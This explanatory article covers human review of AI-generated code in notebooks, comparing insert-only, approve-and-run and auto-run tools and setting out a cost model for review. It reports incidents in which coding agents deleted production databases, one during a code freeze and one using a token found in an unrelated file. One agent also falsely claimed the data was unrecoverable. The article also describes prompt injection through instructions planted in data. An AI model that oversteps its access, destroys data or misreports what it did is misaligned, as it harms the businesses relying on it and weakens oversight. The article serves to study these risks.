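# Human Review of AI-Generated Code Before It Runs: Notebooks and the Evidence on Reviewers

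## What does it mean to review generated code before it runs?

Reviewing AI-generated code before it runs means reading code that an AI model has written and deciding whether a computer should execute it. The question comes up constantly in computational notebooks, the documents in which many scientists, data analysts and journalists now do their analysis, because a single keypress runs the code written there. Some AI assistants write code into a notebook and leave a person to run it. Others run the code themselves, with or without asking permission first.

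### Cells, kernels and stored outputs

Huang and Hillman's *A Reflection on Human-Notebook Experiences in the Era of AI* describes notebooks as documents that combine running code, text and graphics in one interface, so people can record an analysis step by step as they do it. Jupyter is the best-known notebook program, and several other tools also use its file format.

A notebook is a column of cells, each a block of code or text that a person can run on its own. According to Project Jupyter's user guide, *The Jupyter Notebook*, a person runs a cell by pressing Shift-Enter or clicking a "Play" button. The notebook program then sends the cell's code to the kernel, a separate process that executes it and returns the result, and displays that result under the cell.

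In an ordinary notebook, typing on the page changes only the text on the screen. Code takes effect when it reaches the kernel, which can typically read files, delete them or contact other computers with the same rights as the person who started it. An assistant that runs code in the kernel can have those rights too. According to *Use Genie Code for data science*, a guide by the data-platform company Databricks to its own assistant, the assistant is limited to the data and operations for which the user has permission. If an analyst can overwrite their company's tables, this limit does not stop the assistant from overwriting them too.

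The kernel also keeps values in memory. If one cell sets a variable to 10, any later cell can use it, and Project Jupyter notes that the kernel stays active even after the person closes the browser window. OpenSARLab, a notebook service for satellite radar data, recommends restarting the kernel before rerunning a notebook because old values can interfere. Running cells out of order causes similar trouble.

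Finally, a notebook stores outputs in the same file as the code. According to Project Jupyter's *The Notebook file format*, each code cell holds its source, a list of outputs and an execution count, which is either a whole number or empty. A colleague who receives the file can therefore look at a chart without running anything. A generated cell, meaning one whose code an AI model wrote, usually shows whether it has run, because it has no execution count or output before its first run. The format has no comparable field for recording whether anyone has read the code.

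### Generating, reading, running and judging

"I had the AI make a chart" covers four separate acts: a model generates the code, a person reads it to work out what it would do, the kernel runs it, and someone judges whether the chart answers the question. Any step except generation can be skipped, and the reading can happen after the code runs.

*Plainbook* (2026) describes a notebook in which people write each step in plain language. Some users found it faster than the AI helpers in Google's Colab or the editor Visual Studio Code, where they had to call up the helper, generate the code, accept it and run it. Reading the code is not on that list, but the list covers only steps that require a click, and reading doesn't. For complex tasks, the paper describes refining a prompt until the results seemed correct, then trying the cell on smaller data and inspecting how it behaved, so most of the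 checking was of the result.

Jupyter has a rule that accepts running a notebook as a substitute for reading it. To protect people who open notebooks from strangers, Jupyter blocks certain active content, such as JavaScript output, until the notebook is marked as trusted. According to Project Jupyter, executing the whole notebook is enough to make it trusted, so a user can meet the requirement by pressing "Run All" without reading any of the code.

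An "accept" button gives a person a chance to review code, but they can click it without reading. What the click does also varies by tool. In an older version of the Databricks assistant, accepting a proposed change put the code into the cell without running it, so the person could still review it there. In other tools, the same click runs the code. In some notebooks, an edit can trigger a run. *Point, Revise, Review* (2026), a paper on working with an AI agent in the notebook program marimo, notes that marimo reruns the cells that the agent's changes affect. Review before execution therefore requires a person to read the code while rejecting it would still keep it from running.

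### One request under three arrangements

Suppose an analyst has a notebook open with a table of sales already loaded in the kernel, one row per order, running from January 2024 to June 2026. She types "plot sales by month". Suppose also that the assistant writes the same two lines of Python whichever way it is set up:

```python
sales["month"] = sales["order_date"].dt.month
sales.groupby("month")["amount"].sum().plot(kind="bar")
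```

The first line puts the month number from each order's date in a new column. The second adds up the order amounts for each month number and draws a bar for each total.

In an **insert-only** tool, the assistant adds code to the notebook, but only the person can run it. Jupyter AI's *Magic commands (optional)* describes a tool of this kind, which places the generated code in a cell below the request. The analyst sees a new cell containing the two lines, but no chart. She can leave the cell there as long as she likes, read it, change it, delete it, or run it without reading it. When she presses Shift-Enter, the kernel runs the code and the chart appears for her to judge.

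In the **approve-and-run** arrangement, the assistant proposes code and runs it once the person accepts. The analyst sees the two lines with a permission prompt, a request shown before the assistant acts. In Databricks' version, the choices are "Allow" and "Skip". The code does not run if she skips it. If she allows it, the assistant sends the code to the kernel, the chart appears, and the assistant processes the output. It may then add a sentence about which months look strongest and propose another cell, with another prompt. An assistant that works through several steps like this, using tools and reading the results, is called an agent. Snowflake's *Agentic Notebook in CoCo Desktop* uses nearly the same request as its example, "Plot monthly revenue from SALES". The agent drafts cells, the person clicks "Keep", and the agent runs them and reports the output.

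She has the same chance to read the code as under insert-only, but her part in running it has changed. Before, nothing ran until she started it. Now a process is waiting for her answer, and one click ends her review and runs the code. In some tools, the click comes before the code appears. Google Cloud's *Use the Colab Enterprise Data Science Agent with BigQuery* describes a tool in which the person clicks "Accept & run" on a written plan, and the code appears in the notebook as the plan runs. She would be approving a plan to plot sales by month, which is hard to object to, before she could read the two lines of code.

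In **auto-run** mode, the assistant runs its own code without asking each time. The analyst types her request and can watch the cells appear and execute, or leave until they finish. Deepnote, a commercial notebook, works this way by default. Its agent adds, edits and executes blocks, shows its changes as they happen and ends with a summary of them. If the first attempt fails, an agent can use the error message to rewrite the code and try again. At the end, the analyst has a chart, some text and the code that produced them, and she can still read every line of that code, but only after it has run.

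Code can be checked automatically even under auto-run. By default, Databricks uses an AI classifier that approves actions that carry out the user's request and is meant to block those that go beyond it. The company also tells users to review and test AI-generated code before running it, which fits awkwardly with a default that lets the agent run the code. However well the classifier works, it is not human review, so a tool that relies on one counts as auto-run for every action the classifier approves.

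These arrangements are often settings within one product. Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, which covers coding agents generally, not only notebooks, describes a manual level, an "assisted" level in which a language model assesses each action and refers those it does not approve to the person, and a level that allows everything. An analyst might switch between these levels in an afternoon, so it is hard to tell from the product she uses whether anyone reads her code.

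### Damage and false belief

The two lines above mistakenly keep the number of the month and drop the year, so thirty months of orders end up in twelve bars. January to June each combine three years of sales, and July to December only two. If the business had sold a steady 100 units every month, the chart would show 300 for each of the first six months and 200 for each of the rest. The first half of the year would look 50 percent better than the second, a strong seasonal pattern that doesn't exist. This is a silent error, meaning that the code runs without an error message but returns a wrong result. It causes harm if the analyst believes the chart, or passes it to someone who hires extra staff for the spring.

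Now suppose the assistant had written something different. Some orders have no date, so the code removes those rows and saves the shortened table over the original file. The chart could be perfectly correct this time, and the orders are gone. That loss is a side effect, a change that running code makes outside its own result. Deleted files and sent messages belong here too. (The two-line version has a trivial side effect of its own, since it leaves a new column in the table for every later cell to see.)

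These two harms, which a reviewer might prevent, occur at different times. Damage happens as the code runs, so reading the code afterwards can explain where the orders went but cannot stop the deletion. A false chart does no harm until someone acts on it. Before then, the analyst can read the code, compare one bar with a monthly total she already knows, or notice that two and a half years of data have produced only twelve bars. Reading the code before it runs may well catch the missing year too, but only the first harm strictly requires review before execution.

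Even when the concern is damage, the need to review code before it runs depends on what other protections are in place. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GOEX*, distinguish "pre-facto validation", where a person checks an action before it happens, from "post-facto validation", where the person checks the outcome. They argue that checking the outcome is in many cases much easier, because code is notoriously difficult to understand. They acknowledge that an unchecked action may do something nobody intended, so they pair late checking with one of two protections. The first is undo, where a system with enough access to a database or file store can keep earlier versions and restore them. The second, for actions that can't be undone, such as an email sent some time ago, is to limit the possible damage in advance, for instance by letting an assistant read mail but not send it. A sandbox, an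 isolated environment that limits what running code can reach, is an example of the second protection. If the analyst's code works on a disposable copy of the sales file, reading the code first is no longer the only protection for the orders.

None of this prevents the false chart. The two lines of code draw the same twelve bars inside a sandbox as outside it, and Patil and colleagues themselves observe that isolation alone cannot ensure the outcome matches what the user meant.

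The separation between the harms also weakens when an agent takes many steps without a pause. Suppose it computes the monthly totals and then, in the same run, uses them to order stock from a supplier. If the totals are wrong, they cause damage before anyone has looked at them. Late review was good enough when there was time to judge the chart, but here somebody would have to check the totals before the ordering code runs.

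### Review before running and review before merging

Programmers usually use "code review" to mean a check before code is merged, rather than before it first runs. In a shared software project, one programmer writes a change and typically runs and tests it. A colleague then reads the change before the team merges it into the common version that everyone builds on. By then, any damage the code would do to its author's machine, such as deleting a folder, has probably already happened. The colleague is protecting the shared project and the people who will later use or maintain it, and may take a day to finish the review.

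The analyst with her two lines, by contrast, asked for the code herself a minute ago. It has never run, and she may never need it again after today. She may also know the sales data far better than she knows Python, while a colleague reviewing a merge is normally a programmer. A notebook can go through both kinds of review, and Jupyter AI's instruction to review generated code "before you run it or distribute it" covers both. Studies of merge review can show how good trained people are at finding faults by reading code, but they are only indirect evidence about someone deciding whether to run a cell.

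## Why have a person run the code instead of the assistant?

Guides for researchers and students often recommend reading generated code before running it. Fritsche Lab's *Critical Eye*, a chapter on writing research code with language models, requires readers to check what the code changes, what it assumes and whether it matches the project plan before they run or trust it.

Some reasons for having a person run the code are much better than others. A reader might stop code that deletes something, or notice that the assistant misunderstood her request, called a function that doesn't exist, or followed an instruction that somebody planted in the data. Even if she finds nothing, she has taken responsibility for the run and may have learned how the analysis works. All of this assumes that she reads the code and understands it well enough to object.

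### Three deletions, and whether a reader would have stopped them

The best reason to review code before it runs is to prevent damage. Three published first-hand accounts describe an AI agent deleting a company's live data. None of the deletions happened in a notebook, but a notebook agent with the same passwords could have run the same commands.

In July 2025 SaaStr, a community for people who run business-software companies, was building an app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes software from a description. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, nine days into the work the agent deleted the production database, the one the live app used, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that this happened during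 a code freeze, a period when nobody should change anything. SaaStr had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but the freeze was only text in a conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce it. The agent then claimed that nobody could recover the data, but SaaStr eventually got it back.

A reviewer would plausibly have stopped this deletion. During a freeze, a reviewer should reject every proposed change, so the person would hardly have needed to understand the command. On an ordinary day, however, someone might have approved the same command as a harmless clean-up of test data, because SaaStr admits it never imagined that the test version and the live app shared a single database. According to Replit's *Development and production*, work in the editor now uses a separate development database and does not directly modify live data, a protection that does not depend on anyone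 reading the code.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, founder of the DataTalks.Club courses, describes how an AI agent deleted his data while he was watching on the night of 26 February 2026. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of his existing servers and began creating duplicates. He stopped the run, asked the agent to delete the duplicates and fetched the old file. He didn't notice when the agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be cleaner than deleting the resources through Amazon's command-line tool. The command deleted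 the platform, a database with two and a half years of student work, and the automatic backups. Amazon restored the data about 24 hours later.

Grigorev saw this action coming and allowed it because it "looked logical". He knows Terraform well enough to teach it, according to *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with him. But `terraform destroy` looks the same whether the state file lists a few spare servers or a business's entire infrastructure. To catch the mistake, he needed to see what the command would delete. Terraform can print that list in advance, and a production database on it would have been hard to miss. Grigorev no longer lets agents execute Terraform commands. He reads every plan and runs the destructive commands himself, which is close to the insert-only arrangement.

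At PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, nobody had a chance to review an AI agent's actions before it deleted company data. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a practice version of the live system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system required no confirmation. The next morning, rental firms had customers arriving for cars and no record of their bookings. Leib (2026) later reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's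 entire database* that PocketOS had its data back.

A permission prompt would probably have worked here, because the request contained the word `volumeDelete` and the job did not call for deleting anything. But the request identified the volume only by a code of letters and numbers. The agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but a hurried reviewer could easily have made the same guess. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that customers can now undo a deletion made through this route within 48 hours, a fix that does not depend on a reviewer.

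At Replit and PocketOS, a reviewer only had to notice a deletion where there should have been none. Grigorev was expecting a deletion and had to notice that it covered the wrong things, which is much harder. An incident from September 2026 would have been harder still to catch, if it happened as described in a single Reddit post, since deleted. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the live files alone, but the test folder contained 614 links that pointed back to those files. The agent wrote a script to clean out the folder. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a safeguard in the script that protected the linked folders but not the folders nested below them. The script deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. A reviewer would have seen a script that emptied a test folder and included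 a check for links, which might well have reassured them.

These cases show how a review can succeed or fail, but not how often agents destroy data, because people write posts about disasters and rarely about an agent deleting the right folder.

### Misread requests and invented functions

For most analysts, a wrong result is probably a more common problem than a lost database. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025, updated in 2026) classifies the bugs reported in 126 peer-reviewed studies, the latest from June 2026. Functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, appeared in 83 percent of the studies. Stability bugs, a broad group that includes crashes, slowness and code that is hard to maintain, appeared in 59 percent, and syntax bugs, where the code breaks the rules of the language and cannot run, in 48 percent.

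These are shares of studies, not of bugs, so they don't measure how likely the analyst's next cell is to be wrong. Many of the models are also old. GPT-family models appear in 85 percent of the studies, and some of the survey's worked examples come from GPT-3.5 and Codex. The survey is much better evidence about which kinds of mistake occur than about how often current models make them. It also has very little information about damage. Only one or two studies reported bugs involving databases or access permissions, and the survey excluded studies that focus mainly on security.

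Studies of functional bugs most often reported semantic and logic errors, where the code runs but does not do what the person wanted. In a similar example from the survey, a lease agreement gave every amount in US dollars, but the code generated for it treated them all as Ether, a cryptocurrency. A person who knew the lease could spot this by reading the code, even with little programming experience.

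The best argument for having the person who made the request review the code is that she knows things the assistant doesn't. "Plot sales by month" could mean one bar for each of the twelve months of the year or one for each month since January 2024, and only the analyst knows which she meant. A written plan gives her something to compare the code with. In Fritsche Lab's example, the plan is to keep one body-mass measurement per patient, from the latest visit, so the reviewer looks for the lines that group the records by patient and sort them by date.

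Misunderstandings are also among the harder mistakes to find. Gao and colleagues describe a questionnaire in which 34 software practitioners and researchers said that most bugs in generated code were easy to identify, except for misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases. These answers were people's impressions of their own work rather than a test of what they caught, but they suggest that reviewers struggle most with the mistakes that only a person is well placed to notice.

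Invented functions are a weaker reason for review. Language models sometimes call functions or packages that do not exist (hallucination). To catch one by reading, the analyst would have to know what the package contains. If she runs the cell, Python stops at the missing function and prints an error naming it. TeachBooks' *The importance of human-in-the-Loop*, a programming course text, notes that generated code that fails to compile is easy to spot, while logic errors can be much harder to detect.

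There are two exceptions, in which it matters that someone looks at the code before it runs. If a cell overwrites a file on its third line and calls an invented function on its tenth, it has already overwritten the file when the error appears. And if an assistant tries to install a package under an invented name, someone may have registered that name, in which case the installation would succeed and bring in a stranger's code.

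### Instructions hidden in data

When an assistant reads files, web pages or query results, some of the text may be instructions that other people wrote for it. A comment field in the sales table, for example, could contain an instruction for any AI that reads it to send the table elsewhere. A model can treat such text as part of the user's request and write code to carry it out, a problem known as prompt injection.

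A human reviewer is useful here because she knows what she asked for. Fritsche Lab's checklist for reviewing an agent's work includes added packages, shell commands and calls to outside services. A line that posts the sales table to an unknown address would stand out next to two lines that draw a chart, but much less in a cell of 200 lines. If the planted text asked only for certain orders to be left out, the resulting code might look like ordinary data cleaning. Blocking the code's internet access would stop it from sending the table out, but not from omitting those orders.

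### Responsibility and understanding

Grigorev wrote that losing his database was his own fault because he had relied too heavily on the agent. Crane blamed two vendors, Cursor because its agent broke its own safety rules, and Railway because its system allowed the deletion without confirmation. When a person presses "run", it is at least clear who decided to run the code. This matters in research, where an author has to answer for a published figure however she produced it.

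But making someone responsible for an error does not prevent it. If the analyst approves a cell without reading it, she is responsible for what it does, but her data is no safer. She can also be accountable without reviewing the code before it runs. For example, she could let the agent work on a copy of the sales table, check the chart carefully, and take responsibility for it when she sends it to a colleague.

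The argument from understanding has a similar weakness. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis observes that a programmer working alone on unfamiliar code has to understand it, or the work soon stalls. A reviewer, however, can accept a change while wrongly believing they understand it, and nothing in the review exposes the mistake. Spinellis cites a study in which students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers, and he suspects the same is true of code. He adds that generated code tends to look right even when it is faulty, so readers trust it more than they should. His argument draws on general psychology, and he did not test anyone reviewing code.

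If he is right, a person can run the assistant's code herself for months without learning much about her own analysis. The benefit comes from reading the code carefully, which she can also do after the run. It may even be easier then, because she can use the chart on the screen to see what each line did.

### The case for letting the assistant run its own code

Review takes time, and agents produce a lot to review. If an agent writes twenty cells and each takes a minute to read, the analyst spends twenty minutes reading. If she goes to lunch after the third cell, the agent waits until she comes back. Spinellis argues that people need a better understanding of a system when they work on it with AI than when they work without it, so a newcomer may need more than a minute to review a cell properly before clicking "Allow".

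Approval also slows down the agent's corrections. Suppose the order dates in the sales table are stored as text. The first of the two lines fails, because Python's data library can't take a month number from text. An agent that can run the cell reads the error message, converts the column and tries again within seconds. Under insert-only, the analyst runs the cell, may have to paste the error back into the chat, and waits for another version, which she also has to run. Her judgement adds nothing here, because she is only passing messages between the kernel and the model.

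She could not have found this mistake by reading the two lines, because whether they work depends on the data. Gao and colleagues give a similar example, a generated function that checks whether all the keys in a lookup table are in lower case. It crashes if the first key is a number, which a reader can't predict without knowing the keys. Researchers also run code to find bugs. Of the studies the survey covers, 39 percent executed the code, 35 percent used tools that analyse it without executing it, and 28 percent relied on people inspecting it.

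By running code, though, an agent mostly corrects the mistakes that produce an error message. The code for the twelve-bar chart runs without an error on the first attempt. A careful agent might look at the chart and notice the missing year, but nothing forces it to. After a few rounds of correction, the code no longer crashes but may still contain silent errors. Because the code runs, the analyst could be less suspicious of it than she should be.

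The case for letting the assistant run its own code is strong when the code can't do much harm. On a disposable copy of the data, the assistant can fail ten times without anyone having to approve the attempts. But if it can write to the company's own tables, a failed attempt may change them before the error appears.

### When a minute of reading pays

A simple cost model shows how these considerations trade off. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Let p be the chance that a cell contains a harmful error, d the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of reviewing one cell, with L and c both in minutes. Review pays when

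p × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that review prevents per cell. It includes d because an error that the reviewer misses causes the same loss as it would have without review.

| Situation | p | d | L | c | Minutes saved per cell (p × d × L) | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly errors | 0.02 | 0.5 | 200 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Cheap errors | 0.02 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | No |
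| Costly errors, weaker reviewer | 0.02 | 0.2 | 200 | 1 | 0.8 | No |

If a reviewer spends one minute reading each of 100 cells, and two contain harmful errors that would each waste 200 minutes, catching one error saves 200 minutes for 100 minutes of reading. If each error would waste only 10 minutes, catching one saves 10 minutes, and catching both saves only 20. Backups and disposable copies reduce the benefit of review in this way, because they make mistakes quicker to fix. Review also saves less when the reviewer misses more errors. If each error would waste 200 minutes but she catches only one in five, reading 500 cells takes 500 minutes, and catching two of the ten harmful errors saves 400. With 200-minute errors in 2% of cells, and one minute to read each cell, she has to catch more than a quarter of the harmful errors for review to save time overall.

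Under the model, it can also make sense to read only some cells. Grigorev's platform was down for about 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes. If one command in a thousand caused a loss like that and a reviewer caught half of them, each minute spent reviewing a command would save only 0.72 minutes on average. If the chance were 2 percent among commands that delete something, each minute spent on one of those would save 14.4. A reviewer who reads only the deletions could then have time to read them properly.

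Careful reading matters because reviewers tend to catch a larger share of errors (d) when they spend more time (c). Suppose the chance of an error (p) is 0.02 and the loss from one (L) is 200 minutes. A one-minute skim that catches 20 percent of errors saves only 0.8 minutes on average, less than it takes. If two minutes of careful reading caught 60 percent, it would save 2.4 minutes on average, more than it takes.

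This model uses averages, which suit small, frequent losses. A business that could not survive losing its bookings should pay more than the average loss to avoid it. L is also hard to estimate for a false chart, because it depends on who acts on the chart and whether anyone checks it first.

The analyst can still make a reasonable guess at most of these quantities. She can time her own reading, and she knows roughly what a cell can reach and how much harm losing it would do. She can count how many generated cells turn out to be wrong, although the count will leave out silent errors that nobody found. She has much less evidence about d, because she never sees the errors she misses and, if Spinellis is right, her confidence that she understood the code is a poor guide. Whether her review is worth the time therefore depends on an empirical question, which researchers can answer most directly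 by giving people code with known errors and counting how many they find.

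## How does generated code get into a notebook cell?

The time between generating code and running it depends on the software that puts the code in the notebook. The simplest tools write one cell per request and leave the user to review and run it.

### A request in one cell, code in the next

With Jupyter AI, an add-on for Jupyter, the analyst can type her request for a sales chart into a notebook cell. She uses a magic command, a line starting with a percent sign that IPython, the software behind Jupyter's Python kernel, treats as an instruction to itself. Once she has loaded the add-on and set a default model, the cell could look like this:

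```
%%ai -f code
Plot sales by month from the table called sales.
Its columns have these types: {sales.dtypes}
```

The `%%ai` command sends the lines below it to a language model, and `-f code` asks for the reply as code. Without that option, the reply appears as formatted text.

Before sending the request, Jupyter AI replaces the expression in curly brackets with its current value. By default the command also sends the previous two exchanges with the model, but the analyst has to supply anything else herself. If she left out the third line, the model would have to guess the date column's name. The list of column types could also show that the date column holds text, but not whether she wants twelve bars or thirty.

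The user presses Shift-Enter to send the request, and the reply appears below as a new, unrun code cell. Shift-Enter also runs the new cell, so someone used to working down a notebook that way could run it out of habit.

The documentation warns readers to review generated code because the code may have "negative side effects" or call functions that don't exist. The warning doesn't mention silent errors such as the twelve-bar chart.

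If a generated cell fails, the user can ask Jupyter AI for a corrected version without pasting in the error. Jupyter AI keeps the notebook's code and errors in numbered lists, so the user can include cell 7's code and error in a request by writing `{In[7]}` and `{Err[7]}`. The corrected code arrives in another new cell, which the user also has to run.

### Why the new cell doesn't run by itself

The mechanism behind such a command is short. Enthought's *It doesn’t take ✨magic✨ to integrate ChatGPT into your Jupyter workflow* builds a similar one, `%%llm`, in about thirty lines of Python. Here is the core of it, with `ask_model` standing in for the call to the model:

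```python
@register_cell_magic
def llm(line, cell):
    code = ask_model(cell)
    get_ipython().payload_manager.write_payload(
        dict(source="set_next_input", text=code,
             replace=False, execute=False))
```

The first line registers `%%llm` as a command. When the analyst runs a cell that starts with `%%llm`, IPython passes the rest of the cell to the function as `cell`. The function sends that text to the model with an instruction to return only code, then strips the formatting marks from the reply.

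The function needs the last step because it runs in the kernel, while the notebook program controls the page. It passes IPython a payload, a message that goes back to the notebook program with the results of the run. The payload's label, `set_next_input`, makes the program put the text in a cell, and `replace=False` makes that a new cell, so the request stays where it was.

`execute=False` probably does nothing, though it appears to protect the analyst. Jupyter's published message specification gives this payload a label, a text and a choice about replacing the current cell, but no field for running the new one. In *set_next_input() and execute next input from Python*, Wetschoreck (2018) asked on a Jupyter mailing list how to fill the next cell and run it as well. MinRK, a Jupyter developer, replied that he didn't believe JupyterLab, the project's newer interface, allowed the kernel to trigger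 this, and that it would take a plug-in.

The generated cell does not run automatically because the older message format that inserts it has no way to start it. The specification's main example of the format is `%load`, a command that copies existing code into a cell, and nothing in it suggests that the format was meant as a safeguard against AI-generated code. Jupyter also lists payloads as deprecated, meaning developers should stop relying on them, but it has not yet built a replacement. The replacement might well let a cell run as soon as it is inserted.

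A tool's author can still bypass the format. The `%%llm` function already runs in the kernel with all of the analyst's permissions. If its last step were `get_ipython().run_cell(code)`, IPython would execute the model's reply immediately, and her request would look the same. Whoever wrote the command decides whether it only inserts code or also runs it, and she has to find out which from the documentation or by trying the command on something harmless.

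The payload route limits how much code arrives at once. According to a reply in the forum thread *How to programmatically add serveral new cells in a notebook in JupyterLab*, JupyterLab seems to use only the first such payload from a run, so one command adds one cell, and the analyst has to make another request to get more code to read. That cell can still be long. One of Jupyter AI's examples asks for a function and five test cases in a single request.

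Some tools use the `replace` setting. genai, another add-on with a command of this kind, has an `--in-place` option that overwrites the request with the generated code. This keeps the notebook shorter but removes the request, which a later reader would want to compare with the code.

Agents in version 3 of Jupyter AI, the current version, can also run cells. This version moved the magic commands to an optional package, so users who want the insert-only command have to install that package separately.

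### Insert buttons and "Accept and Run"

Jupyter AI also offers a chat panel beside the notebook. According to the *User Guide*, each block of code in a reply comes with a toolbar. The analyst can use it to copy the code, insert it as a new cell above or below the selected cell, or replace the selected cell with it. She then runs the cell as she would any other.

Here she sees the code before deciding whether it belongs in her notebook, which `%%ai` doesn't allow. If she inserts a cell above one that has already run, the order on the page no longer matches the order in which the kernel ran the code. Replacing a cell needs more care, because the old code may have worked and she can no longer see it next to the new version.

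JetBrains' *AI Assistant in Jupyter notebooks* describes a tool that offers both insert-only and approve-and-run options. In PyCharm Professional and DataSpell, two of the company's code editors, the analyst clicks a button between two cells, types her request and gets a suggestion. "Accept" adds the code to the cell for her to keep working on. "Accept and Run" adds it and runs it unchanged. She gets the same two buttons when the assistant edits an existing cell or fixes one that failed.

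The assistant can also analyse the notebook's data and offer a few ready-made prompts, so the user doesn't have to write the request. If she picks one and clicks "Accept and Run", she gets a result without having put a question into her own words, so she has nothing definite to check the code against.

| Route | Where the code first appears | What she does next to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Jupyter AI, `%%ai -f code` | New cell below the request | Runs the cell |
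| Jupyter AI, chat panel | Chat panel | Inserts the code, then runs the cell |
| JetBrains, "Accept" | Suggestion in the notebook | Clicks "Accept", then runs the cell |
| JetBrains, "Accept and Run" | Suggestion in the notebook | Clicks "Accept and Run" |

By this count, "Accept and Run" takes no fewer steps than `%%ai`. But with `%%ai`, the code is already in an ordinary cell, and she can leave it there for a week. In JetBrains' tool, she has to accept a suggestion to keep it, and "Accept and Run", which also produces the chart, is as easy to click as the button that only accepts the code.

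Removing a click can reduce reading only if people use the pause before the second click to read. JetBrains' guide gives no figures on this, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the analyst gets 100 suggestions and reads 40 before clicking anything. With "Accept", she reads another 15 in the notebook before running them, perhaps because she wants to change a colour or a variable name. With "Accept and Run", those 15 run unread. If 2 percent of cells contain an error that would waste 200 minutes, and she catches half the errors in the cells she reads, the 15 extra readings prevent 0.15 errors on average. That saves 30 minutes but takes 15 minutes of reading and 100 extra clicks.

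The extra click would therefore be worth keeping only if she reads those 15 cells. If she presses Shift-Enter straight after "Accept", the click adds a second each time and she catches nothing more. She may also read some of the missed cells after they run, which is early enough to catch a false chart but too late to prevent damage.

### Where the code should appear, and whether to label it

In *On the Design of AI-powered Code Assistants for Notebooks*, McNutt, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 14 existing tools, then interviewed 15 data scientists at one large software company about what they would prefer. They showed them slides with mock-ups that put the assistant in a pop-up attached to a cell, in its own cell between the others, or in a side panel.

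Participants did not clearly favor any one position for the assistant. Some liked having it between cells because it was familiar and kept the order of the analysis clear, while others said it cluttered the notebook. The side panel suited people who wanted to keep suggestions apart from their own work. One said, "I don't like to mess with my code...unless I'm sure". Others didn't want to split their attention between two parts of the screen. Several expected the pop-up to break their concentration.

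They agreed much more about what a suggestion should show. Nearly all of them wanted an assistant that offers several alternatives to show each one's code next to its output. With the sales chart, an analyst who knows no Python would immediately notice if one alternative drew twelve bars and another drew thirty.

But a tool has to run code to show its output, so these previews remove the main protection of insert-only. If one of the alternatives overwrites the sales file, the orders are gone before she has chosen anything. Previews make sense when the alternatives run on a disposable copy. The side-panel mock-up included a sandbox where people could try suggestions before dragging them into the notebook, and some participants said this would make them feel safer. Two others worried about how much computing power previews would use and proposed running only the alternatives a person selects.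 That would also reduce the risk of damage, provided she reads the code before selecting it.

McNutt and colleagues also showed a design that inserts incomplete code with gaps for the person to fill in. Three participants particularly liked it, and one called it "transparent and honest". Of the designs in the study, it comes closest to making people look at the code, because they have to type something to complete the cell. They could still fill a gap correctly and miss a mistake on the next line.

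Participants saw little point in recording where code came from. The researchers showed them a marker for generated cells, an automatic summary of the exchange with the assistant, and a browsable log. Ten of the 15 said they cared only about the quality of the output, not how they had reached it. Some compared generated code to code copied from Stack Overflow, which most of them didn't credit either. Five said they trusted any notebook a colleague gave them and saw no need to check where its code came from. The researchers concluded that people should be able to treat an assistant like a ghostwriter, with no record of its involvement.

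That advice is reasonable for getting people to adopt a tool, which was much of the study's focus, but it is weak for catching errors. A colleague who trusts the analyst's notebook assumes that she understood its code. If a model wrote half the cells and she ran them without reading them, that assumption is wrong, and nothing in the notebook would show it. The interviews are also old for this field. The participants had typically used an AI assistant for one to three months, and they were judging slides rather than using the tools.

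Jupyter AI adopted the opposite principle, that users should know when it has generated content. When someone runs one of its magic commands, the add-on records its involvement in the output's metadata, which is stored in the notebook file. Jupyter doesn't normally display this metadata on the page, so a colleague would have to look for it. A visible label would be more useful to her, though it would quickly become inaccurate as people edited the code. It also wouldn't show whether anybody had checked the cell, which is what she most needs to know.

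In a second study, an assistant's suggestions appeared in a side panel next to a real notebook. *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?* (Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2024) gave 13 experienced analysts about 75 minutes to investigate whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Analysts could copy any code in a suggestion with a button, or click the suggestion to scroll to the part of the notebook it was about. The assistant was really a researcher in another room, who wrote the suggestions with help from ChatGPT (a "Wizard-of-Oz" study).

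Most of the suggestions were about planning the analysis, such as adding a player's age to the model, and many came with code. The analysts used 47 (52 percent) of the 91 planning suggestions that they could reasonably have built into their notebooks. The researcher had taken care to make the suggestions good, so the other 44 should not be counted as errors caught. Nine of the 13 analysts said that suggestions they had found unhelpful would have been useful at a different moment.

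Still, the result is a point in favour of the side panel, because suggestions that an analyst ignored stayed in the panel, outside the analysis. With `%%ai`, ignored code stays in the notebook until the analyst deletes it.

### What an unrun cell guarantees

Insertion guarantees that generated code, good or bad, does nothing until a person acts. This doesn't depend on the model's judgement or on a filter. But that person may not be thinking about the generated cell. Suppose the analyst asks for her chart at the end of the day and goes home without reading the reply. The next morning she presses "Run All" to reload her tables, and the generated cell runs too. If it contains the line that overwrites the sales file, she destroys the orders with code she never decided to run. A colleague who opened the notebook and pressed "Run All" would do the same. The guarantee is weaker still in marimo because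 it reruns cells automatically.

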